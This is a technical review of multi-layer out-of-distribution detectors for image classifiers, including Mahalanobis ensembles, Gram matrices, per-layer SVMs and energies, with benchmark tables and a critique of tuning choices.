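In 2018, Lee and colleagues combined Mahalanobis scores from several layers and reported AUROCs above 99%. Five years later, the same method scored about 60% on a standardized benchmark when the test images resembled the training data. Part of the gap comes from the images Lee and colleagues used to tune the method, and part from the images they used to test it.

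### The feature ensemble step by step

Lee and colleagues called their combination of distances from several layers a feature ensemble. At the end of each block, it needs the mean of every class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, computed from the training images. With four blocks and ten classes, that makes 40 means and four matrices. The matrix for a layer with 512 features has 262,144 entries.

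For a new image $x$, let $d_{\ell,c}(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance at layer $\ell$ to the mean of class $c$. The detector repeats three steps at every layer:

1. Find the closest class $\hat c$ at that layer. Other layers may have a different closest class.
2. Move every pixel value up or down by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction brings the image closer to that class:

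$$\hat{x}_\ell = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x\, d_{\ell,\hat c}(x)\big).$$

3. Run the changed image through the network and take the score $M_\ell(x) = -\min_c d_{\ell,c}(\hat{x}_\ell)$.

The final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$.

The pixel change makes every image score as more familiar, including the unfamiliar ones. It helps only if familiar images gain more. For a small $\varepsilon$, the gain is approximately

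$$M_\ell(x) - \big(-d_{\ell,\hat c}(x)\big) \approx \varepsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial d_{\ell,\hat c}}{\partial x_j}\right|,$$

where $j$ runs over the pixel values. Suppose a familiar image starts at −500 and an unfamiliar one at −530, and the absolute gradients sum to 10,000 and 5,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ the scores rise by 14 and 7, and the gap widens from 30 to 37. Anthony and Kamnitsas point to empirical evidence that the distance usually changes faster for ID inputs, but nothing in the method guarantees it. The step is also expensive. The gradient differs from layer to layer, so each layer needs its own backward pass and its own second forward pass.

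Lee and colleagues chose the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by logistic regression. They took a validation set of ID images (labelled 1) and OOD images (labelled 0) and fitted

$$P(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)\big)}.$$

Layers that separate the two groups get large weights, and the others get weights near zero. Weights can also be negative, so the detector can use a layer on which the unfamiliar images score as more familiar than the familiar ones. Lee and colleagues argued that poor layers therefore do little harm. This holds as long as the validation images resemble the images the detector will be used on.

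### What the lower layers contributed

Lee and colleagues computed the score separately at each block of a 100-layer DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 to see which depth detects best. They tested it on SVHN, LSUN, TinyImageNet and a set of adversarial images made with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted class. Early blocks often detected these inputs better than the final features did, for example on LSUN, TinyImageNet and DeepFool. They report similar trends on ResNet.

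All three examples involve pixel-level traces. An adversarial image has the same visible content as the original. The LSUN and TinyImageNet images were the shrunken copies with resizing noise that Zhang and colleagues left out of their benchmark. The strong results of the early blocks are therefore little evidence of how well those blocks detect new classes.

The ablation used a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data.

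| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax baseline | 89.88% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final layer | 93.92% | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final layer, with pixel change | 98.30% | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 98.37% | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, with pixel change | 99.14% | 3.6% |

Used alone, the extra layers raised the AUROC by 4.45 points and the pixel change raised it by 4.38. With the pixel change in place, the extra layers added less than a point. The comparison with the plain final-layer score also favours the additions, because Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of both on validation data, whereas the plain score has nothing to tune.

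Another experiment by Lee and colleagues gives a better reason to look below the last layer. They searched for images that minimize the distance to a chosen class mean at the penultimate layer of a ResNet-34. The resulting images look like random noise, yet the network assigns them to the chosen class. Because the search put them near a class mean, a plain Mahalanobis detector on that layer is unlikely to detect them. The full detector separated them from CIFAR-10 images better than the softmax baseline and ODIN did. It also did so when the search minimized the distance at every block at once, so the extra layers alone can't explain the result. Lee and colleagues credit the pixel change in particular.

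### Weights fitted to known unfamiliar images

For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, the validation set held 1,000 images from each, so the weights were fitted to the same kind of OOD images used in the test. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues objected that detection with known OOD data is "a typical toy problem of two class classification" and doubted that features are Gaussian anywhere but very deep in the network.

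Lee and colleagues also tried a version that needs no OOD data. They fitted the weights and $\varepsilon$ on ID images and adversarial copies made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The table gives the AUROC of the full method on ResNet-34.

| Trained on | OOD data | Tuned on the OOD data | Tuned on FGSM images | Softmax baseline |
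| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 99.5% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunken | 99.7% | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.4% | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 98.2% | 87.9% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunken | 98.2% | 82.3% | 75.8% |

The results without OOD data were still very good on CIFAR-10, as the reviewer thought, but on CIFAR-100 the detector lost 10 to 16 points. Its FPR95 against SVHN rose from 8.1% to 58.1%, so it accepted more than half of the house numbers. DenseNet lost less on CIFAR-100, with a drop of a tenth of a point against LSUN (98.0% to 97.9%) and about five points against SVHN (97.2% to 91.8%). How well adversarial images stand in for OOD images therefore depends on the network, and someone building a detector without OOD data can't find out in advance.

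### Why raw scores cannot simply be added

Without validation images, the obvious choice is to weight every layer equally. Raw Mahalanobis scores are poorly suited to this because their scale depends on the number of channels in the layer.

If the features at each layer are independent and Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID image to its own class mean follows a chi-squared distribution. With $n$ channels, its mean is $n$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2n}$. The standard deviation is therefore 11.3 for 64 channels, 16 for 128, 22.6 for 256 and 32 for 512.

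Now take an unfamiliar image that stands out only at the 64-channel layer, where its distance is three standard deviations above the ID average. That is $3 \times 11.3 \approx 33.9$ units. If the four layers are independent, their variances add, so the raw sum has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2(64+128+256+512)} = \sqrt{1920} \approx 43.8.$$

The image is $33.9/43.8 \approx 0.8$ standard deviations above average in the sum. The ordinary variation of the wide layers has drowned the signal.

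Standardizing each layer first repairs part of the damage. If $m_\ell$ and $s_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's score on ID images, the combined score is

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \frac{M_\ell(x)-m_\ell}{s_\ell}.$$

Each term now has a standard deviation of 1, and the sum of the four terms has a standard deviation of 2, so the same image stands out by $3/2 = 1.5$ standard deviations.

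The raw sum does better than the standardized sum when the signal is at a wide layer. A shift of three standard deviations at the 512-channel layer is 96 units, which is 2.2 standard deviations of the raw sum but only 1.5 of the standardized sum. Because convolutional networks get wider with depth, the raw sum implicitly favors deep layers. Logistic regression avoids this problem because its weights can correct for any difference in scale.

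Scores from real layers are correlated, which also weakens the standardized sum. If every pair of layer scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum would be $\sqrt{4 + 12 \times 0.5} \approx 3.2$, and the image would stand out by only 0.95 standard deviations.

### Chest X-rays with squares, rings and pacemakers

The LSUN and TinyImageNet results don't show how the best layer changes when the unfamiliar feature is controlled. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this with CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung and held out 10% of the images. They then made OOD images by pasting an artefact at a random position into those held-out scans, so that the OOD images differed from the ID images only in the artefact. They computed the score after every operation in the network, including each convolution,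 batch normalization and ReLU.

Grey squares covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image were easiest to detect in earlier layers, and the AUROC was poor at the last hidden layer. Larger squares were easier to detect than smaller ones. Detection of a white ring peaked at a different depth. When Anthony and Kamnitsas optimized the layer weights for one artefact, detection of the other got worse, so no single weighting suited both.

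On these X-rays, scores taken after a ReLU were generally better than those taken after the preceding convolution and batch normalization. Anthony and Kamnitsas don't explain this, but averaging each feature map may be the reason. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the next turns the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 into 0, 5, 0, 0, −5, 0, which averages to zero, as it would for any object that doesn't touch the border. After the ReLU, the −5 becomes 0 and the average is above zero, which indicates an edge. The ReLU can also hide an unfamiliar input, as in the example of the frog feature.

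To test on real differences, they labelled half of CheXpert's frontal scans by hand, because the dataset's own "support devices" label was unreliable for the purpose. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in patients without devices. In one task the OOD images showed pacemakers. In the other, the network was trained only on scans of men and the OOD images were of women. Both tasks are covariate shifts, since the diagnosis stays the same and the appearance changes. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five folds.

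| Score | Pacemaker, ResNet-18 | Sex, ResNet-18 | Pacemaker, VGG-16 | Sex, VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax baseline | 58.4% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| ODIN, tuned on OOD data | 66.1% | 60.4% | 70.3% | 64.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Mahalanobis, equal-weight sum of layers | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
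| Mahalanobis, oracle layer | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

At the last hidden layer, the score was barely better than chance and slightly worse than the softmax baseline. Choosing the best layer gained 17 to 21 points. This oracle figure overstates the method's performance because it is the highest of dozens of values measured on the OOD test images. Summing the scores without the last hidden layer doesn't require using the OOD test images to choose a layer, and on ResNet-18 it recovered most of the gain.

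Removing one layer from the sum added six to seven points on ResNet-18. The sum was unstandardized, so the last hidden layer may have dominated it, as the 512-channel layer dominates the raw sum above. Neural collapse also preserves only one direction in these networks, because they had only two classes. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested neither explanation, so both are guesses.

The pixel change, which had greatly improved detection for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, added 0.3 points for pacemakers and 0.2 for sex at the last hidden layer of ResNet-18. On VGG-16 it added just under two points.

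### One threshold or several

Because the best depth varied with the artefact, Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed keeping several detectors instead of merging all the scores into one. Their multi-branch detector splits the network wherever the feature maps halve in size, which gives four branches in both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Within each branch, it standardizes each operation's score using the training data and adds the standardized scores.

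With scores taken only after ReLUs, the four branches of ResNet-18 reached 63.6%, 68.8%, 71.7% and 76.2% on pacemakers, from shallow to deep, and the last one beat the oracle layer. For the sex task the third branch was best, but with the pixel change it led the fourth only slightly (72.1% against 71.4%). On VGG-16 the fourth branch was best for both tasks. Always using the last branch would therefore have lost less than a point on the real tasks, even though the last hidden layer, which belongs to that branch, was a bad choice. The synthetic squares, which were easiest to detect earlier in the network, are stronger evidence for using several depths.

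Each of the four detectors has its own threshold, and an image is flagged if any detector flags it. Every extra detector therefore adds false alarms. If four independent detectors each accept 95% of ID images, together they accept only $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$. To accept 95% overall, each must accept 98.7%.

The four-layer example shows when this tradeoff is worthwhile. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that a detector catches while accepting 95% of ID images, assuming roughly normal scores and independent layers.

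| Method | 3 standard deviations at the 64-channel layer only | 3 standard deviations at the 512-channel layer only | 1.5 standard deviations at every layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw sum | 19% | 71% | 88% |
| Standardized sum | 44% | 44% | 91% |
| Four separate thresholds | 79% | 79% | 65% |
| The right layer alone | 91% | 91% | 44% |

Separate thresholds are better when the unfamiliar feature shows up at one depth, and a sum is better when it shows up weakly at every depth. In the last row, any one of the four layers counts as the right layer in the third column.

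Anthony and Kamnitsas set the multi-branch detector's four thresholds by grid search on two OOD tasks, pacemakers and sex, using a ResNet-18 trained on men's scans. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged. Across the two tasks, the multi-branch detector reached 71.4%, against 68.1% for a weighted sum with optimized weights and 67.6% for an equal-weight sum without the last hidden layer. They describe the result as an upper bound because the search used the OOD images. They left to future work how to set the thresholds from ID data alone, other than by dividing the false alarms evenly.

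### The ensemble in a standardized benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran the feature ensemble in OpenOOD v1.5, which forbids tuning on the test classes. For the CIFAR networks, the OOD validation set is 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test set. The table shows AUROC for near and far OOD data. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes.

| Trained on | Ensemble, near / far | Penultimate layer, near / far | Softmax baseline, near / far |
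| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.4% / 73.9% | 84.2% / 89.7% | 88.0% / 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.3% / 66.0% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 80.3% / 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 54.3% / 69.3% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% |
| ImageNet | 49.7% / 67.5% | 55.4% / 74.3% | 76.0% / 85.2% |

In all eight comparisons, the ensemble did worse than the penultimate layer, which did worse than the softmax baseline.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. Guglielmo and Masana list the ensemble's CIFAR-10 results for each out-of-distribution dataset, and their averages match those of Zhang and colleagues. The AUROC was 99.17% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but 61.29% on CIFAR-100. Low-level cues explain this contrast well. The digits' black backgrounds and lack of colour make them unlike any CIFAR photograph in the first layer, whereas CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection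 of small photographs, so they have similar edges and colours and differ only in their classes. Zhang and colleagues chose the near datasets partly for this property.

Shallow layers should do well on Textures, a set of close-up photographs of surfaces, so low-level cues don't explain the 52.47% there. A later rerun in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) suggests that something else went wrong. It built on the OpenOOD software and used OpenOOD's published ResNet-18 networks. The table compares its AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 with the earlier ones.

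| OOD data | Original paper, tuned on the OOD data | OpenOOD v1.5 | 2026 rerun | 2026 rerun, penultimate layer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | not tested | 61.3% | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.5% (shrunken copies) | 59.6% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Places365 (scenes) | not tested | 66.6% | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 99.1% | 77.4% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Textures | not tested | 52.5% | 91.7% | 92.7% |
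| MNIST | not tested | 99.2% | 93.9% | 89.9% |

The same method on the same kind of network scored 39 points higher on Textures. Krumpl and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. A mismatch between validation and test images could explain part of the low scores in OpenOOD v1.5, but not the 59.6% on TinyImageNet, since the validation images came from other classes of that dataset. The implementation or the fit of the weights is a more likely cause, so the 60.4% on near OOD data should not be used to judge whether combining layers works.

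Even in the rerun, the gain was mostly small. The ensemble beat the penultimate layer by one point on photographs and four on MNIST, but lost by one point on Textures. It gained almost ten points on microscope images of tumour tissue (98.3% against 88.7%), which look very different from CIFAR photographs.

On ImageNet, the rerun agreed with the benchmark. With a ResNet-50, the ensemble averaged 54.4% and the penultimate layer 89.8%. In separating MNIST digits from ImageNet, the ensemble reached only 54.7%, while the penultimate layer reached 99.8%. The ensemble's weights were fitted to validation data, which under the benchmark's rules for ImageNet consist of ordinary photographs, and weights that fit those photographs can evidently be useless for digits.

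The penultimate layer's result also depends on the network. Its near-OOD score on ImageNet was 55.4% in OpenOOD v1.5 but averaged 76.5% in the rerun, which used different pretrained ResNet-50 weights. That difference is as large as many of the differences between layers.

### Medical images and weights that move

The ensemble did best on medical images. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built the *OpenMIBOOD* benchmark from 14 datasets covering three tasks: classifying cells in tumour tissue, surgical instruments in video of gallbladder operations, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They tested 24 detectors and concluded that rankings from natural images don't carry over to medical ones. In the rerun by Krumpl and colleagues, which added some very dissimilar datasets, the feature ensemble averaged 98.4% on these tasks, compared with 83.5% for the penultimate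 layer and 57.8% for the softmax baseline. On a benchmark of industrial photographs of grain, nuts and similar goods, the ensemble scored 93.8%, below the penultimate layer's 95.3%.

The tuning favours the ensemble here because Gutbrod and colleagues divided their OOD datasets into validation and test parts, so the validation images can show the same kinds of shift as the test images. By contrast, OpenOOD v1.5 keeps the validation and test classes separate. Krumpl and colleagues mark the ensemble's results with a warning because it was the only one of their 23 detectors that needed real OOD images to set its weights.

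Low-level cues are less of a problem here than they were for LSUN. Tissue images in the benchmark differ in scanner and staining as well as in cancer type, and Gutbrod and colleagues argue that a hospital may want to be alerted to such changes because a classifier trained on little data may fail on them. By that standard, detecting a change of scanner is useful, but it doesn't show that the detector can recognize an unknown disease.

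Krumpl and colleagues also fitted a linear combination of the four ResNet stages on one OOD dataset at a time and tested each combination on all the others. The weights were largest for shallow stages with the tissue images, intermediate stages with the surgical video and deep stages with ImageNet. Within ImageNet, the two near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 related classes) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images), led to different weights. Anthony and Kamnitsas found the same pattern with squares and rings, but here the datasets are real and the differences larger.

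### Joining the features before measuring the distance

A detector that measures one distance on all layers together doesn't need layer weights. PRISM, a detector by Krumpl and colleagues, averages the feature maps of each stage, rescales each stage's vector to length one, and joins the vectors end to end. For a ResNet-50, the result has 3,840 numbers. PRISM uses only ID training images to find the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most. The score is the negative product of the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean within those directions and the squared length of the part of the vector outside them.

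A joint distance can catch what separate distances miss. Suppose one feature at a shallow layer and one at a deep layer both have mean 0 and spread 1, with a correlation of 0.9 on ID images. An image with the values 1.5 and −1.5 is ordinary at each layer, with squared distances of 2.25. The joint squared distance is

$$\frac{1.5^2 + 2(0.9)(1.5)(1.5) + 1.5^2}{1-0.9^2} = \frac{8.55}{0.19} = 45,$$

which is extreme, because the two features almost never disagree on familiar images.

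The table gives AUROC averaged over ImageNet, the medical tasks and the industrial tasks, with no OOD images used for tuning in any row.

| Detector | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 87.0% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer, vectors rescaled to length one | 88.4% |
| The same, at each layer, with equal weights | 90.1% |
| Mahalanobis on the joined vector | 92.8% |
| PRISM | 93.5% |
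| PRISM without rescaling each layer | 87.9% |

Using several layers helped even with equal weights, and joining the layers before computing the distance helped more. Without rescaling, almost all of the advantage over the penultimate layer disappeared, because layers with larger activations dominate the directions of greatest variance. This is the same scale problem that affects the raw sum. Rescaling also helps at a single layer. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that Mahalanobis detectors perform unevenly, with an FPR95 on NINCO of 58.2% for one pretrained model and 31.3% for a similar one. It attributes much of this unevenness to variation in the length of the feature vectors, which conflicts with the Gaussian assumption.

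PRISM did worse on near OOD images, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it scored 68.8% on SSB-hard and 83.4% on NINCO, while the rescaled Mahalanobis score on the penultimate layer alone scored 75.4% and 86.4%. PRISM did better on far OOD data, with 97.8% against 94.7% on Textures and 93.6% against 91.8% on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs. For a CIFAR-100 network tested against CIFAR-10 images, PRISM scored 70.6% and the softmax baseline 78.5%. Shallow features help detect a new texture or a different scanner, but they seem to add mostly noise when only the class is new.

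## Other detectors that read intermediate layers

The Mahalanobis score assumes that features form Gaussian clouds, which is doubtful at early layers. In its results, shallow layers are good at detecting textures and scanners but poor at detecting new classes, and this pattern could therefore come from the score rather than the layers. But the pattern mostly holds for detectors that instead use one-class classifiers, Gram matrices, energies or cosine similarities at each layer.

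### A one-class detector at every layer

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, attached a separate one-class support vector machine (SVM) to every layer. A one-class SVM learns a boundary around examples of a single kind, here all the ID training images together, whatever their class. For an input with features $z$ at some layer, its OOD score is

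$$s(x) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert z_i - z\rVert^2\big),$$

where the $z_i$ are the features of training images and the weights $\alpha_i$ and offset $\rho$ come from training. Each term in the sum is large when the input lies close to training image $i$. An input with few training images nearby gets a positive score, which marks it as OOD.

The detector, called LA-OOD, needs no real OOD images. Wang and colleagues chose $\gamma$, which controls how quickly closeness falls with distance, using pseudo-OOD points made from training features at the edge of their distribution. They then fine-tuned the network together with the SVMs. The final score is the highest score at any layer, so a single layer can flag an image. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-34.

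| OOD data | CIFAR-10: softmax baseline | CIFAR-10: LA-OOD | CIFAR-100: softmax baseline | CIFAR-100: LA-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSUN | 90.2% | 89.1% | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 86.5% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 75.8% |
| SVHN | 84.3% | 97.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Textures | 87.6% | 97.9% | 75.3% | 91.4% |

LA-OOD gained 6 to 16 points on house numbers and textures but lost 10 on LSUN with the CIFAR-100 network. The maximum rule explains at least part of the loss, because layers that can't detect the OOD images still add false alarms.

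Wang and colleagues also tested each layer's detector on its own in a VGG-16, using a mixture of all the OOD datasets and a set of plain-coloured images.

| Layer of VGG-16 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.2% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 79.7% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| 9 | 66.0% | 72.4% |
| 11 | 83.6% | 62.7% |
| 12 | 89.2% | 37.8% |
| 13 | 91.6% | 73.5% |
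| highest score at any layer | 93.7% | 85.3% |

The CIFAR-10 column has two peaks because the mixture contains two kinds of image. SVHN was easiest to detect at layer 5 and LSUN at the last layer. The detectors at the first seven layers caught most of the house numbers, textures and plain colours, and the last two caught most of the LSUN and TinyImageNet images.

In the original tunnel experiments, the tunnel of VGG-16 started at layer 7. If it also started there in this network, it contained both the mixture's best layer (layer 13) and its worst layer other than the first (layer 9). Neither avoiding the tunnel nor always using the last layer would be a good rule here. However, fine-tuning changed every layer, so the tunnel may have moved.

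### Why the best layer moves with the input

Wang and colleagues attribute the two peaks to differences in image complexity. Images of house numbers, textures and plain colours are simple, while an LSUN scene can contain several objects and a busy background. A plain red image has no edges, so the edge filters in an early layer barely respond, which hardly ever happens with a photograph. An LSUN scene has roughly the same edges and colours as a CIFAR photograph. Only their arrangement is unusual, and the network represents arrangement in later layers.

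Complexity can't be the whole explanation. A CIFAR-100 photograph of an apple is about as complex as a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog, yet early layers are poor at telling the two datasets apart, because both come from the same collection. The level at which the OOD images differ from the ID images seems to be what matters. Results on medical data also fit this. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) studies a medical vision-language model, a network that maps images and text into a shared space. It reports that the most useful depth depends on the type of scan, and that fine texture is especially informative.

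Some benchmark images differ at the pixel level because of how researchers shrank them. Suppose an image has fine grain with a standard deviation of $s$, independent from pixel to pixel, and a program shrinks it from 256 × 256 to 32 × 32 pixels. If the program averages each 8 × 8 block, the grain falls to $s/\sqrt{64} = s/8$. Simple linear interpolation uses only the four nearest pixels, so the grain falls only to about $s/\sqrt{4} = s/2$, which leaves four times as much. Real textures are not independent noise, but they show the same kind of effect, called aliasing. An early filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels responds strongly to aliasing.

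This leftover grain is enough to solve the benchmark without a neural network. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10. The mixture's average precision, a metric whose chance level is the share of positive examples, was 99.8% on shrunken LSUN and 99.0% on shrunken TinyImageNet, but 58.1% on LSUN crops, which are not shrunk. The crops have a different flaw. Most of them show patches of uniform colour and texture, so measuring edge strength alone gave about 87.5%. At recognizing a held-out CIFAR-10 class, the mixture scored 11.2%, about chance if one test image in ten belongs to that class.

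*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tested the effect of interpolation by shrinking the same original LSUN images in several ways. The performance of good detectors varied strongly between the versions. *CSI* provides corrected versions of both datasets, labelled "FIX".

### LSUN at opposite depths

Three years before LA-OOD, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, also trained a one-class SVM on each layer's averaged features. They kept only the layer with the lowest detection error on a sample OOD dataset. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this was layer 13 whether the sample was TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN (another set of scene photographs) or SVHN. They concluded that the choice of sample dataset hardly matters and that the best layer is always a low-level one.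 Lee and colleagues had also found LSUN easier to detect in early blocks of a DenseNet, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite for LSUN.

Resizing probably explains much of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues say that Abdelzad's and Lee's studies both shrank images with linear interpolation. They switched to Lanczos interpolation, which uses a wider neighbourhood, because linear interpolation left severe aliasing. Three of Abdelzad's four datasets were scene or object photographs that needed shrinking, so their agreement on layer 13 may reflect a shared resizing artefact. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in colour and texture regardless of resizing. The studies also used different networks, and only Wang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, so interpolation may not be the only cause.

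Abdelzad's rule did badly when Wang and colleagues retested it with the new resizing, using iSUN to choose the layer. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, the chosen layer reached an AUROC of 92.0% on LSUN, slightly above the softmax baseline, but for CIFAR-100 it reached 51.9%, which is close to chance.

Abdelzad and colleagues found that the best layer changes with the ID dataset, even in the same architecture. *Mysteries of the Deep* reports that the best combinations of layers are similar within one ID dataset but differ widely between datasets.

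### Gram matrices

Averaging the feature maps over positions also loses information about which patterns occur together. Suppose two channels have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions in one image, and (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) in another. All four averages are 0.5, so a detector on averaged features can't tell the images apart. The sum of the two channels' products over positions is 2 in the first image and 0 in the second.

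A Gram matrix holds this sum for every pair of channels. Image-generation methods use it to describe texture and style. If the rows of $F_\ell$ are the flattened feature maps of layer $\ell$, Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, computed

$$G_\ell^{\,p} = \Big(F_\ell^{\,p}\,(F_\ell^{\,p})^\top\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1,\dots,10,$$

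with the powers and roots taken element by element. High values of $p$ give more weight to the strongest activations, and these turned out to be much more useful for detection.

For each class, they recorded the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigned to that class. A new image gets a penalty for every entry outside the range of its predicted class, in proportion to the overshoot. If the range is 1 to 4 and the new value is 6, the penalty is $(6-4)/4 = 0.5$. The penalties at each layer add up to a deviation $\delta_\ell$, and the final score is

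$$\Delta(x) = \sum_\ell \frac{\delta_\ell(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\delta_\ell]},$$

where the expectation is the average deviation on held-out ID images. The division keeps layers with many channels from dominating.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct pairs, so storing the full ranges for ten powers, ten classes and two limits takes about 26 million numbers. Sastry and Oore found that using row sums of the matrix instead, which takes only about 100,000 numbers, changed the results by less than half a point.

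On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 with SVHN as the OOD data, the Gram detector had an FPR95 of 2.4%, against 49.5% for the softmax baseline. Across 24 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data, it was best in 15 and about level with the best in six, although it used no OOD images and its competitors included a Mahalanobis ensemble tuned on real ones. It was clearly worse on a CIFAR-100 ResNet tested with SVHN, where its FPR95 was 19.2% against 8.1% for the ensemble.

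When Sastry and Oore used one block at a time, the lower blocks were much more informative in every combination, and the gap was wider for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. This evidence is one-sided, because three of the four OOD datasets for the CIFAR networks were shrunken photographs, and a texture descriptor is well suited to detecting the grain that resizing leaves. They acknowledge that the method performs poorly on near OOD data, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network.

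### Energy at every layer, with an oracle

Guglielmo and Masana used a much simpler statistic. The energy of the logits is the negative of the energy score, so it tends to be high for OOD inputs. They applied the same formula to the activations $a_\ell^i$ of every hidden layer:

$$E_\ell(x) = -\log \sum_i \exp\big(a_\ell^i(x)\big).$$

They then chose the hidden layer with the best AUROC on each OOD dataset as an oracle layer. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, along with two of their attempts to combine all layers without an oracle. In both, they collected the energies of all layers into one vector per image and measured how far it lay from the vectors of training images.

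| OOD data | Energy of the logits | Best hidden layer (oracle) | All layers, Mahalanobis distance | All layers, nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 88.2% | 66.0% | 83.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 88.8% | 92.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% |
| Places365 | 89.3% | 92.1% | 63.7% | 86.0% |
| SVHN | 91.8% | 98.5% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| Textures | 89.5% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 87.5% |
| MNIST | 94.3% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 92.8% |
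| **Near OOD average** | 87.58% | 90.25% | 66.53% | 85.09% |
| **Far OOD average** | 91.21% | 96.00% | 87.59% | 88.98% |

The oracle gained 2.7 points on near OOD data and 4.8 on far OOD data, but neither combination matched even the logits on average. A third combination also fell short of the logits on average. It scored each vector by how badly a small autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) reconstructed it.

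Choosing the layer on the test data and choosing the sign of the score both inflate the hidden layers' results in the oracle column. At some of the best layers, OOD images had lower energy than ID images, the reverse of what the method assumes, and Guglielmo and Masana state that they report whichever direction is correct. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 10% into 90%, so with this rule no layer can score below 50%. By contrast, Wang and colleagues reported 37.8% for layer 12 of their CIFAR-100 network, which the rule would have turned into 62.2%.

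A simple model shows how much these choices could add to the AUROC. Suppose that a network has 20 layers, and that each new dataset shifts the scores at each layer up or down at random, with a standard deviation of half the ID spread. No layer then reliably detects unfamiliar data, and the average AUROC is 50%. Choosing the layer with the largest upward shift for each dataset typically gives a shift of about 0.93 ID spreads and an AUROC of roughly 75%. If the sign of the score can also be chosen for each dataset, the largest shift is about 1.08 ID spreads and the AUROC is roughly 78%. Larger test sets do not remove this gain, because the shifts are real properties of each dataset, even though they don't carry over to the next one.

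Energy is especially prone to this problem because, at a hidden layer, it mostly measures how active the layer is. The energy of four units is $-\log 4 \approx -1.4$ when all are at 0 and about −3.4 when all are at 2. Grainy images should activate early edge filters more than ordinary photographs do, and smooth images less, so detecting the two probably requires opposite signs on the energy score.

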